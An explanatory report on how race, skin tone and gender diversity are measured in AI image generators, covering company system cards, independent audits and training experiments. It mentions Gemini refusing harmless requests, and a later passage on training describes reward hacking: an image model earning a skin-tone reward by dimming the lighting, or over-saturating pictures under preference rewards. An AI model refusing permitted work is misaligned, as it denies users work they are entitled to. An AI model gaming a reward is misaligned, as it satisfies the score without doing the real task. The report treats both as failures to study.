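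OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) states that the model tends to depict people who appear "White, female, and youthful", whereas the addendum reports 86% men for the same model. These findings can both be true. The 2023 description was based partly on images that early users had requested, while the 2025 test used prompts chosen for the purpose, including professions. OpenAI had also tuned the way ChatGPT rewrites users' requests before passing them to DALL·E 3, so that vague requests would include more diverse descriptions of people. Whatever the mix of causes, a claim that DALL·E 3 favours women or men describes the model's output for a particular set of prompts.

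OpenAI expected two other measures to be more useful than these shares. One is the frequency of heterogeneous outputs, which is the share of prompts whose 20 images fell into more than one category, the reverse of Google's measure. The other, which OpenAI calls skew, is Shannon entropy on a scale from 0, when all images fall into one category, to 1, when they are spread equally.

| | Entropy, DALL·E 3 | Entropy, GPT-4o | Mixed prompts, DALL·E 3 | Mixed prompts, GPT-4o |
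| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, individuals | 0.17 | 0.27 | 35% | 46% |
| Race, individuals | 0.13 | 0.36 | 52% | 85% |
| Skin tone, individuals | 0.18 | 0.50 | 61% | 96% |
| Gender, groups | 0.82 | 0.95 | 95% | 100% |
| Race, groups | 0.27 | 0.50 | 80% | 100% |
| Skin tone, groups | 0.26 | 0.61 | 89% | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than DALL·E 3 in every row. But several of its scores for mixed prompts are already 100%, so they can't rise further. Its skin-tone score is close to that limit at 96%, even though 59% of the individuals had light skin and almost none had very dark skin. A prompt counts as mixed if just one of its 20 images differs from the rest. If a model produced light skin 85% of the time and medium skin 15% of the time for a prompt, that prompt would count as mixed in about 96% of tests.

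### Why an almost four-to-one split scores only 0.27

Entropy measures how evenly images are spread over categories. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of k categories, the normalised version is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

A category with no images adds nothing to the sum. Dividing by log k makes an even spread score 1 for any number of categories. OpenAI doesn't give its formula, but its scale from 0 to 1 implies this division.

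GPT-4o's individuals were 79% male and 21% female. Putting those shares into the formula gives 0.74, and OpenAI reports 0.27.

The likely explanation is that OpenAI computed the entropy for each prompt separately and then averaged the results. If one prompt always gives men and another always gives women, the pooled images are balanced and have an entropy of 1, but each prompt has an entropy of 0, and so does the average.

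OpenAI reports that 21% of the people were women, 46% of the prompts produced both men and women, and the average entropy was 0.27. A hypothetical set of 100 prompts with 20 images each would come close to these figures if 40 prompts produced only men, 14 produced only women, and 46 produced 17 men and three women each. The results would be 20.9%, 46% and 0.28. Other arrangements would also fit, but in all of them more than half of the prompts produce a single gender, and the mixed prompts have about the same average entropy as a 17-to-three split.

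The results for group prompts are consistent with this explanation. A picture of three construction workers can include both men and women, so the images for a single prompt can be close to balanced. GPT-4o's groups were 56% male and 44% female, which gives a pooled entropy of 0.99, and OpenAI reports 0.95. If OpenAI had simply used a different formula, the gap should be large here too. The race and skin-tone scores for individuals also fit. Pooling would give 0.53 for race and 0.67 for skin tone, and the reported scores are lower, at 0.36 and 0.50. This is expected because the average entropy of equally large sets can't exceed the entropy of the pooled sets.

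The average over prompts matters more to users, because someone who asks for a plumber doesn't benefit from the women the model draws as nurses. But a reader who sees 0.27 next to a split of 79 to 21 could easily think one of the figures is a mistake.

OpenAI's target score is less clear. The company writes that no single balance is "correct" and that it doesn't expect its models to reach either end of the entropy scale. It also says that future work on gender will focus on raising both measures. It hopes eventually to adapt pictures to the user's location, which could lower the scores. For example, a generator that gave users in Seoul mostly Korean doctors would be better adapted to them but would score lower on race.

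### Race and skin tone on the same model

Unlike most audits, OpenAI's tables give both race and skin tone for the same models and kinds of prompt, so the two measures can be compared. For individuals, 96% of GPT-4o's prompts produced more than one skin tone, and 85% produced more than one race. For DALL·E 3, the figures were 61% and 52%. Both measures rate GPT-4o as more diverse than DALL·E 3, but skin tone makes both models look more diverse than race does, by 11 percentage points for GPT-4o and nine for DALL·E 3.

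If the two percentages cover the same prompts, then for at least 11% of prompts GPT-4o produced people with several skin tones whom the classifier assigned to one race. Some of this variation is surely real, since people of one race differ in skin tone, but some could come from lighting. OpenAI doesn't publish the images or a table of skin tone by race, so readers can't tell how much comes from each.

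The overall shares allow similar minimum estimates. The classifiers labelled 67% of the people in GPT-4o's images as White but only 59% as light-skinned, so at least 8% were labelled White with medium or darker skin. They labelled 19% as Black but only 12% as dark-skinned and almost none as very dark, so at least about 7% were labelled Black with light or medium skin. The true figures could be much higher.

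DALL·E 3 is a more worrying case for anyone who uses skin tone as a proxy for race. After rounding, 0% of the people in its images were Black, 0% were Indian and 0% were dark-skinned. Yet 61% of prompts produced "mixed" skin tones, and so counted as diverse, because 10% of the faces were classed as medium rather than light.

The entropies for race and skin tone aren't directly comparable, because the formula divides by log k, where k is the number of categories, and race has seven categories here while skin tone has four. GPT-4o scored 0.50 on skin tone and 0.36 on race, but this difference could come entirely from the number of categories. An even split between two categories would score 0.50 when there are four to choose from and 0.36 when there are seven.

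Leaving out the division doesn't make the comparison fair either. With base-2 logarithms, both of GPT-4o's scores would be about 1.0 and both of DALL·E 3's about 0.36, so the apparent advantage of skin tone would disappear. But undivided entropy tends to rise with finer categories, even for the same people. If FairFace had one Asian category instead of three, the race score for the same pictures would probably be lower.

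Google's and OpenAI's scores are also hard to compare. Imagen 3 showed both genders for 84.5% of Google's generic prompts, and GPT-4o did so for 46% of OpenAI's prompts for individuals. GPT-4o scored higher on skin tone, with 96% to Imagen 3's 80.3%. The companies used different prompts and bins, and probably different classifiers, and Google's number of images per prompt is unknown. Any of these could explain the differences in scores.

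### Diversity where it does not belong

All of these scores rise when a model's pictures of people vary more, even when variety doesn't fit the prompt. In early 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after it varied their race and gender in historical scenes where this was inaccurate.

Google's Gemini app had just gained the ability to generate pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reported that many people were outraged by images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by the app's apparent refusal to generate images of white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google paused the feature in February, after critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke".

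Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the app to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the app had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

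A heterogeneity score would have counted Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers as an improvement. Such scores make sense only for prompts that leave skin tone and gender presentation open, and someone has to judge which prompts do so before running the classifier.

The episode also shows that testing a model can reveal little about how a product built on it will behave. Raghavan writes that Google built the feature on Imagen 2. In Google's profession test, that model gave 71% of people one of the three lightest skin tones. From that figure alone, one would have expected too little variety in the app, but users complained of too much. Google warns that products built on Imagen 3 may perform differently from the configuration it tested.

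OpenAI had encountered a milder form of the problem a few months earlier. It had ChatGPT add descriptions of people to vague requests, and ChatGPT sometimes added them where they made no sense. In one example from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card, a scene about tiny potato kings gained a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and a young white woman with freckles alongside the potatoes.

By 2025 OpenAI had a test for unwanted variety. It used prompts that don't name a race or gender but, in the company's view, make them clear, such as "The founding fathers". The score is the share of cases in which the people in the images have the expected attributes, and a perfect model would show no variation. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o scored 97%, which OpenAI considers close enough to the maximum that it can learn little more from the test.

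Running this test alongside the others is an improvement, because a model can no longer score well by varying everyone's appearance regardless of the prompt. But the test covers only easy cases, such as the founding fathers, whose appearance no one seriously disputes. Because it expects zero variation, it can't include harder prompts like "a Roman senator" or "a sailor in Nelson's navy", for which some variety would be accurate but unlimited variety would not.

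OpenAI gives "A stereotypical Indian person" as its other example of a case where the appearance is uniform. That may be true of the race label, but it is not true of gender or of skin tone, which varies widely in India. If the expected attribute is race, a model that drew every Indian with the same medium-brown skin would pass this test, even though its users could reasonably complain of a stereotype.

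Google checked for the same kind of failure in Imagen 3, but only qualitatively. Its testers looked for images that did not match the group a prompt specified, whether explicitly or through historical or cultural context. They found that the model behaved as users would expect but published no score.

### What the companies published afterwards

Later documents from both companies are much less informative about who appears in the pictures.

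Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (May 2025) lists representation among the subjects that specialist teams evaluated, but gives no results. Google's testers used the same 140 professions for the *Veo 3 Tech Report*, on a video generator, with 16 videos for each profession. They write that the model "appears to skew towards lighter skin tones when race is not specified", but don't say by how much. They also switch from race to skin tone, as though leaving race unspecified were the same as leaving skin tone unspecified.

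Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) contain no figures for skin tone or gender, but they include long tables of human ratings for skills such as editing, text rendering and infographics.

OpenAI's reporting changed in a similar way. In the addendum, OpenAI called heterogeneous outputs and entropy "key metrics for measuring progress toward a more representative model". OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, includes neither metric and instead reports how often the system blocks images that break its rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, breaks such results down into categories including sexual content, hate and self-harm, and has no demographic figures either.

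Google and OpenAI may well still be measuring diversity in their models' images. Google mentions a representation test in Imagen 4's model card but did not publish the results, and there could be other tests that no card mentions. But OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o are from March 2025, and it has since released image models that its published figures don't cover.

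## Independent audits that measured race and skin tone on the same images

OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o suggested that race and skin tone can give different impressions of the same model's diversity. OpenAI didn't publish the images, so outsiders could only calculate minimum overlaps. Academic auditors generate their own images, so they can compare the two measures more directly.

### Two models with the same share of white people

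In February 2026, Balestri audited Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He used four prompts, "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". He generated 400 images per prompt with each model, 3,200 in all. He then labelled race and gender with DeepFace and assigned skin tones with his own colour measurement.

DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the Google model's figures and 96.9% of the OpenAI model's as white, but the two models' average skin tones differed by a full step on the Monk scale. Over the four prompts, Google's figures averaged 4.6 and OpenAI's averaged 3.6. On the Fitzpatrick scale, 92% of OpenAI's figures but only 55% of Google's fell into the two lightest types. These differences suggest that skin tone is not a good stand-in for race.

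Google's model mostly drew white people with somewhat darker skin, though someone who saw only the skin tones would probably conclude that it drew people of more races. About 245 of its 1,600 figures measured as Fitzpatrick type IV or darker, but DeepFace labelled only 65 of the 1,600 as anything other than white. So at least about 180 figures were both labelled white and measured as type IV or darker.

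The counts for the rarest groups, worked out from Balestri's percentages, are even stranger:

| Figures out of 1,600 | Google | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled Black | 0 | 38 |
| Fitzpatrick type IV | about 212 | about 4 |
| Fitzpatrick type V or VI | about 33 | 0 |

An auditor counting Black people would find a few in OpenAI's pictures and none in Google's, but would find the opposite when counting the two darkest skin types. At least 34 of OpenAI's 38 Black-labelled figures must have measured as type III or lighter. Perhaps the model generated light-skinned Black people, the lighting correction brightened dark faces too much, or DeepFace misclassified their race. Balestri doesn't discuss these cases, but he has published the images, so someone could check.

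Which model's skin tones vary more depends on the scale used. For the prompt "a person", the standard deviation on the Monk scale was 1.48 for OpenAI and 0.61 for Google, but on the PERLA scale it was 0.78 for OpenAI and 0.95 for Google. The order probably reverses because the Monk scale has several very pale tones close together, so small differences among pale faces count as whole steps.

### Gender, make-up and braided hair

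DeepFace labelled 93.7% of Google's figures as women, compared with 29.4% of OpenAI's. The pooled share is 61.5%, which suggests a mild skew even though both models were heavily skewed in opposite directions. OpenAI's results also varied widely between prompts. "A human being" produced 0.8% women and "someone" produced 72.5%, although most people would treat the two phrases as nearly interchangeable.

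Balestri suspects that gender explains part of the difference in skin tone between Google's and OpenAI's images. He noticed that the women often wore blush and warm-toned make-up on their cheeks, which his skin measurement includes, and that the men more often appeared in flat or cool light. Since the people in Google's images were nearly all women, make-up could have made them measure darker than those in OpenAI's.

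This is plausible, but Balestri's tables don't support it very well. Among OpenAI's prompts, "someone" had by far the most women and also the lightest average tone, 3.42. "A human being" produced almost only men and averaged 3.50. Google's pictures for "a person" and "someone" were both at least 99% women, yet they averaged 5.14 and 4.49. Balestri writes that women had darker skin than men across models and prompts, but his paper doesn't break skin tone down by gender, so it's unclear how large the difference was. Measuring only the forehead, where people rarely wear blush, would help show how much of it came from make-up.

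Other details of a picture can change the skin tone that a model draws, as well as the tone that software measures. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested three open image generators with prompts that named a skin tone and varied the hairstyle, clothing, background and lighting. When a prompt asked for pale skin and braided hair, one of them, FLUX.1-dev, tended to draw darker skin than requested. More careful measurement would not remove this effect, because the model itself links braided hair with darker skin. A similar link between gender and skin colour could make the women a model draws darker than the men, even without make-up.

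### Comparing generated people with the census

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked whether the people a model draws match the US population. Their proxies are jobs, places and surnames in the prompt, which correlate with race without naming it. US courts accept such evidence in discrimination cases, for example when a lender turns down applicants from certain neighbourhoods.

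They wrote 50 prompts of each kind, such as "a person from Baltimore" and "a person with the last name Charles", and asked for a plain ID-style portrait to keep the pictures comparable. They generated 100 images per prompt with each of three models (Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell), for a total of 45,000 images. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts pictures as input, then classified each person as White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other.

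For each prompt, Mucher and colleagues compared the resulting shares with census data using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the model's shares of the k categories, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the census shares. The distance is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no category in common.

Suppose the census gives 60% White, 12% Black, 20% Hispanic, 6% Asian and 2% other for some job, and a model draws 80%, 4%, 8%, 8% and 0%. The differences add up to 44 percentage points, and the distance is half that, or 0.22. This means 22 of every 100 pictures would have to change category to match the census. Because of chance, a model that followed these census shares perfectly would still score about 0.06 on average with 100 images.

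Flux averaged 0.310, Imagen 0.312 and Stable Diffusion 0.452, which means nearly half of Stable Diffusion's images would have to change category. Stable Diffusion did worst on surnames, at 0.523. But all three models did well on surnames with a clear national origin, scoring below 0.1 on "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim".

Flux and Imagen have almost identical average total variation distances, but only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 pictures were labeled Black, the fewest of the three models. Imagen fell short of the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5%. Total variation distance counts all mismatches equally, so a model that leaves out Black people can score the same as one that differs from the census in a less troubling way.

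### How far the race labels can be trusted

All of these distances depend on Gemini's labels. To test them, two members of the research team labelled a random sample of 300 images, and Mucher and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

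The two human labellers reached a kappa of 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with Gemini. If chance agreement were 30%, these values would mean matching labels on about 85% and 80% of images. Gemini therefore agreed with the labellers almost as often as they agreed with each other. However, both labellers belonged to the team and had probably discussed the categories, so two people who had never met might have agreed less.

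For Hispanic faces, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) was only 0.463. Of the disagreements about who was Hispanic, 59% were between Hispanic and White, and 33% were between Hispanic and Asian. Gemini tended to label faces Hispanic when the two people labelled them White, and the two people also disagreed with each other. Skin tone would do little to resolve these disagreements, since Hispanic people can have any skin tone.

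Imagen was the only model that consistently overrepresented Hispanic people for prompts about places, but Gemini's tendency to overcount Hispanic people could have produced that result. The finding that Stable Diffusion underrepresented them for every kind of prompt is more reliable, because Gemini's errors would have raised the count.

Kappas from different studies are hard to compare because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how common each label is. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 30 people sorted 100 Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers by race and gender, with a kappa of 0.611, much lower than 0.786. But 85% of the managers were white men, so labellers would often agree by chance, and a kappa of 0.611 could still mean that they gave the same label about 90% of the time.

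### What a census benchmark assumes

Using the US census as the standard assumes that viewers are American, or at least want American proportions. Stable Diffusion did badly partly because its images showed a much larger share of Asian people than the US population has. As Mucher and colleagues point out, the world's population also has a much larger Asian share, so a global standard would probably have improved Stable Diffusion's score and might have changed the ranking.

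Scoring a model on demographic accuracy also assumes that it should reproduce present demographics, including the results of past exclusion. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, so a model that drew 5% of lawyers as Black would score perfectly on this prompt, and one that drew 13%, close to the Black share of the population, would lose points. Mucher and colleagues don't recommend demographic accuracy as a goal, and leave that choice to schools and other buyers.

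The data also differ in how race is determined, since Americans report their own race on the census, whereas Gemini classifies it from a face. Some people who report being Hispanic or Black look white to strangers, so even photographs of a perfectly representative sample of Americans would not score 0.

### Black people with lighter and darker skin

Stable Diffusion would rank first among the models by variety of skin tone but last by closeness to the census. The people in its images had darker skin on average than those in the other models' images, and their skin tones varied more. The people in Imagen's images had the lightest and most uniform skin tones.

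Comparing the two rankings isn't quite a fair test of skin tone as a proxy for race, because one measures how varied the skin tones are and the other measures how closely the mix of races matches the US census. A model that drew every race equally often would have varied skin tones but be far from the census. Testing the proxy requires looking at skin tone within a single race label.

Mucher and colleagues compared race labels with skin tone, which they measured using L*, the CIELAB measure of lightness. Most figures with an L* below 40 were labelled Black, but many Black-labelled figures were lighter. The average L* of Black-labelled figures was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen. Imagen produced only 40 figures with an L* below 40, so at least 132 of its 172 Black-labelled figures had an L* of 40 or more.

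An auditor who defined "dark" as an L* below 40 would therefore count the typical Black person that Stable Diffusion generates but miss the typical one from Flux or Imagen. The category edges from the previous section cause a similar problem. By lightness alone, Imagen's average Black-labelled figure is closest to Monk tone 6 and Flux's to tone 7, so Google's scheme puts them in different categories, "4–6" and "7–8". The error in using skin tone to estimate the number of Black people differs between models, so it doesn't cancel out when an auditor compares them.

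Measuring skin tone can also reveal differences among people given the same race label. Black-labelled figures tended to have lighter skin when the prompt named a job than when it named a place or a surname, most clearly in Flux. An audit that only counted Black people could not detect this pattern, which is relevant to colourism. Mucher and colleagues also tested whether Black people were shown with lighter skin in better-paid jobs, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

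Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, give a reason for caution about seeing it as good that Stable Diffusion draws Black people with darker skin. They studied 93 identities that psychologists had listed as stigmatised in the United States, including ethnic groups, illnesses, disabilities, religions and poverty. They prompted three older versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 2.1 and XL) for 50 pictures of each identity, along with pictures of "a person" with no stigma named. They compared skin tones by the identity in the prompt and didn't assign a race to anyone in the pictures.

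Across the stigmatised identities, the average L* fell from 66.5 in version 1.5 to 57.5 in XL. Skin also became less red, with the average hue angle rising from 42° to 52°. Wilson and colleagues measured hue because other research had found that people with yellower skin report more discrimination.

Their third measure was how similar the skin tones were within each prompt. They averaged the colour difference between each figure's skin and the prompt's average skin colour. Viewers can barely tell two skin tones apart when the difference is below 5. The plain "person" prompt averaged 8.0 in version 1.5 and 4.8 in XL. In XL, two thirds of the pictures of stigmatised people had a difference below 5, compared with less than a third in the earlier versions.

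From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to XL, the skin lightness (L*) in pictures of Black or African American people fell from 45.9 to 32.7, while the average over all stigmatised identities fell by only two points. Wilson and colleagues interpret this as growing stereotyping. Mucher and colleagues found a similar lightness in a later Stable Diffusion model but presented the dark skin in its images as part of the model's diversity. The two teams measured skin differently, so their numbers are only roughly comparable.

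Either reading can be right, and how much skin tone varies within each racial group helps decide between them. If a model draws every Black person at a lightness (L*) of 50 and everyone else at 65, and an update moves the Black people to 32, the gap between the lightest and darkest skin more than doubles, but no group becomes more varied. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, skin tones also varied more within racial groups than in the other two models, so its variety didn't come only from drawing Black people with very dark skin.

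Wilson and colleagues' own tables appear to weaken two of their claims. They say in their abstract that Stable Diffusion makes ethnic groups more uniform in skin tone than other groups. The results for version 1.5 fit this claim fairly well, but in XL the ethnic prompts produced more variety than the plain "person" prompt and most other groups. They also argue that newer versions draw multiracial people as members of the more stigmatised group, citing an L* of 60 or less. But the plain prompt averaged 58 in both of those versions, so a value under 60 is weak evidence for this claim.

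Perhaps their most interesting figure, which they don't discuss, is XL's average L* of 38 for the prompt about someone working class or poor, almost as dark as for Black people. The model might have drawn poor people as Black, as white people who had worked in the sun, or in dim light. Skin tone can't distinguish these possibilities, so a race label would have helped here, despite its faults.

### Varied skin on similar faces

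A model that drew the same face every time, varying only the skin colour and using each of the ten Monk tones equally often for every prompt, would have a normalised entropy for skin tone of 1, the highest possible score, and every prompt would count as heterogeneous, whereas a model that drew a thousand completely different people, all at tone 5, would score 0.

To detect the repeated face, auditors need to measure how similar the faces are. A neural network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers like those that CLIP produces. The auditor then computes the cosine similarity of two lists a and b:

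cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lists' lengths. Two identical faces score 1, and unrelated faces score much lower.

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 1,000 pictures for each of six racial groups and measured how similar each picture was to the others in its group. Pictures of White people varied the most and pictures of Middle Eastern people varied the least, with an average similarity of 0.61. In a sample the researchers inspected by eye, all the Middle Eastern men had beards and brown skin.

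Part of that similarity could come from the network instead of the pictures. A network trained on few Middle Eastern faces might be bad at telling them apart and give high similarity scores even to photographs of different real people. The best check would be to run the same measurement on real photographs. AlDahoul and colleagues provide a partial check. After they trained the image generator further on varied photographs of real people, the similarity among its Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41. The same network measured both sets of images, so it can't account for all of the original similarity.

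This sameness seems to affect viewers. In a survey experiment, Americans who saw six of the original model's pictures of bearded Middle Eastern men gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards than people who saw no pictures. Those who saw a set with varied facial hair gave lower estimates.

Mucher and colleagues measured similarity with two embeddings, one for the face and one for the whole picture. For each group, they took the average similarity between its members and subtracted their average similarity to people in other groups. Black-labelled people had the highest within-group similarity in all three models. For Asian people, this difference was larger for whole pictures than for faces, which suggests that style and composition repeated more than facial features.

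Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the most varied skin tones, but also the most similar faces and the most similar pictures overall. Its average whole-picture similarity was 0.614, compared with 0.592 for Imagen and 0.500 for Flux. Its portraits of "a person from Oakland" and "a person from Queens" had a face similarity of 0.838. The repetition is much milder than in the imaginary model with one face, but an audit that measured only skin tone would not have detected it and would have ranked Stable Diffusion 3.5 first.

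Measuring skin tone can also miss whole groups of people. AlDahoul and colleagues criticise an earlier method for balancing generated images by skin tone because it can't tell Asian and white people apart if their skin is equally light. They generated 10,000 pictures for each of 32 professions, and in 13 of those professions less than 1% of the people were labelled Asian. Among sushi chefs, 92% were. The firefighters were labelled 50% Black, 41% white and 0% Asian, so a chart of their skin tones would probably look well balanced.

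The race classifier used for these counts assigned the requested race to 88% of generated faces, compared with an accuracy of 78% on real photographs. AlDahoul and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier is well suited to generated images. The figure might also be higher because the image model draws every group according to a stereotype, which makes the faces easier to classify.

### Clusters instead of labels

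In an older audit, *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid labeling the gender or ethnicity of generated people, arguing that such people have neither. They first asked DALL·E 2 and two early versions of Stable Diffusion for people described by 68 combinations of gender and ethnicity, such as a Black woman at work. They used software to sort the 2,040 pictures into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then generated pictures of 146 professions and assigned each picture to the cluster it most resembled.

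About 40% of the profession pictures fell into a single cluster, which came mostly from prompts for white men or for people of unspecified gender. In the fifth of professions with the most Black workers, 22.1% of American workers were Black. The clusters associated with the word "Black" contained 16.8% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4.5% of those from DALL·E 2.

This method avoids labelling any particular figure as Black. But to compare the images with labour statistics, Luccioni and colleagues had to decide which clusters matched the words "woman" and "Black", which reintroduced those categories. The clusters also reflect how the models depict Black people when prompted to. If that depiction is a stereotype, a Black doctor who doesn't fit it could be placed in another cluster, and the count of Black doctors would be too low.

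The same team looked for sameness without using labels, by aligning the faces generated for a profession and averaging them into one image. The average is sharp if the faces look alike and blurry if they differ. This can reveal a profession for which the model keeps generating nearly the same person, though someone still has to judge how blurry the average is.

### Causes and real use

None of these measurements show why a model draws the people it does. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its training data, which would explain the 93.7% share of women, but another explanation would fit equally well, and only Google could check which is right. Similarly, Luccioni and colleagues could access DALL·E 2 only through OpenAI's service, so they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts.

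Public training data can help narrow down why a model generates the proportions it does. AlDahoul and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of "a person" with 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, a collection of internet images that they identify as its training data. Women made up half of the sampled faces but only 35% of the generated people, while White people made up 63% of the sampled faces and 47% of the generated people. The model therefore didn't simply copy the proportions in that sample, though it might have been trained on a different part of the collection.

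The audits also don't show what users get in practice. Researchers wrote all the prompts and gave "sushi chef" the same weight as "doctor". Users may ask for one far more often than the other, add details that change who appears, or discard several images before keeping one.

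## Experiments that train or prompt models towards a better score

Audits measure models as their developers released them. Other researchers change a model, or the prompts it receives, and then measure it again. Because they keep everything else the same, they can say with some confidence that their change caused the difference in score, but they can't assume that the score still measures the same thing.

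Suppose a classifier sometimes mistakes a pale face in dim light for a dark-skinned one. In an audit, this adds some error to the count but doesn't change the pictures. But if researchers reward the image model whenever the classifier detects dark skin, the model can also earn the reward by dimming the light, which may be easier to learn than drawing different people. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking.

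*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes training with another kind of reward, HPSv2, a program that predicts which pictures people will prefer. The score kept rising, but at around step 160 the pictures became severely over-saturated. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found similar behaviour with a wide range of rewards.

### Ethnicity as a proxy for skin tone

In an early experiment at the AI company Runway, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on synthetic pictures of varied people (*Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, 2023). They created about 89,000 prompts by combining 57 ethnicities with 170 professions, several age groups and other details, and generated one picture per prompt. They then tested the fine-tuned models on 340 prompts that named no ethnicity or gender, generating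 ten pictures for each.

Esposito and colleagues wanted varied skin tones and used ethnicity as a "rough proxy" to get them. Auditors usually do the reverse, measuring skin tone to learn about race. The researchers stress that they don't think people of a given ethnicity should have a particular skin tone. But their method works only as far as the image generator links the two, so the training pictures probably repeat the generator's stereotypes. If it draws every Nigerian with very dark skin, the retrained model learns from those pictures. One of the two clothing options in the prompts was "wearing ethnic clothes", which could add further stereotypes. The test counted only gender and three skin tones, so it couldn't show whether the retrained models drew people of more ethnicities.

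To score the models, Esposito and colleagues used the disparate-impact ratio:

Disparate impact = share of the group in question / share of the favoured group

A ratio below 0.8 counts as biased. Initially, 81% of the people in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images were light-skinned and 18% were dark-skinned, a dark-to-light ratio of 0.22. After training with captions that named ethnicity and gender, that ratio rose to 0.55, and the ratio of women to men rose from 0.45 to 0.89. Training without those words produced 61% women, a ratio of 1.57, which also passes because the test has no upper limit. If women were treated as the favoured group, the ratio for the same images would be 0.64 men to women, which fails.

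The labels came from BLIP-2. Esposito and colleagues labelled 750 random pictures by hand, and BLIP-2's labels matched theirs 99.9% of the time on gender but only 63.4% of the time on skin tone, with just three tones to choose from. Errors this common can badly distort the measured shares, and here they could also affect the training. For their most even result, the researchers used BLIP-2 to select equal numbers of light-, medium- and dark-skinned training pictures. BLIP-2 then labelled the people in the retrained model's pictures as 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark. If BLIP-2 tends to mistake light-skinned people in warm light for medium-skinned ones, the model would learn to draw more light-skinned people in warm light, and BLIP-2 would count them as medium. Checking the retrained model's pictures by hand could reveal this, but the paper doesn't say which models produced the 750 pictures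 that were checked.

### A reward for even skin tones

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, used a skin-tone classifier as the reward itself. In reinforcement learning, a model generates pictures, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. The researchers, most of them at Pinterest, used software to caption 240 million pictures of people and removed captions that mentioned race or ethnicity. Stable Diffusion 2 then drew 16 pictures for each caption it received, and the classifier sorted them into four skin tones. With p₁ to p₄ as the four shares, the reward was

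r = −√[(p₁ − ¼)² + (p₂ − ¼)² + (p₃ − ¼)² + (p₄ − ¼)²]

The best possible reward is 0, for four pictures of each tone, and the worst is about −0.87, for 16 pictures of one tone.

On a test with 100 occupations, the distance from an even spread (the reward without its minus sign) fell from 0.556 to 0.453. A model would score 0.556 if it gave 73% of people the same skin tone and split the rest equally among the other tones, and 0.453 if that share were 64%. Zhang and colleagues write that training "greatly reduces" the bias, which seems overstated. Another training method, RAFT, had almost the same score, 0.464, but its pictures were over-saturated and less realistic.

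Zhang and colleagues also hired raters to compare models. For each prompt, the raters saw two sets of six pictures and chose the one with the more diverse skin tones. Their guidelines were to look for "a balanced distribution of light and dark skintone" and included examples.

The raters could have noticed some classifier errors, such as counting pale people in dim light as dark-skinned. But they could hardly have noticed if skin tone was a poor proxy for diversity, because the guidelines defined diversity as skin tone. A rater who followed the guidelines would prefer six pictures of the same man, half with light skin and half with dark, to pictures of six very different people with medium skin. To test the proxy, the researchers could have asked other raters, without mentioning skin, which set showed a wider variety of people.

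Training for other goals can also reduce diversity. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the model using ImageReward, another score that predicts human preferences, the distance from an even spread of skin tones rose from 0.567 to 0.659. Training for skin tone alone lowered the ImageReward score from 0.273 to 0.093. Training for both goals and a third, drawing the right combination of objects, improved both measures, to a distance of 0.499 and an ImageReward score of 0.701.

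Part of this conflict may come from biases in the preference scores. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) sought higher scores by adjusting the random noise from which each picture starts, without changing the image models. When they did this for either ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as White afterwards, although the prompts didn't mention race. A drop in ImageReward after diversity training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the pictures got worse.

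### Letting the user choose the target

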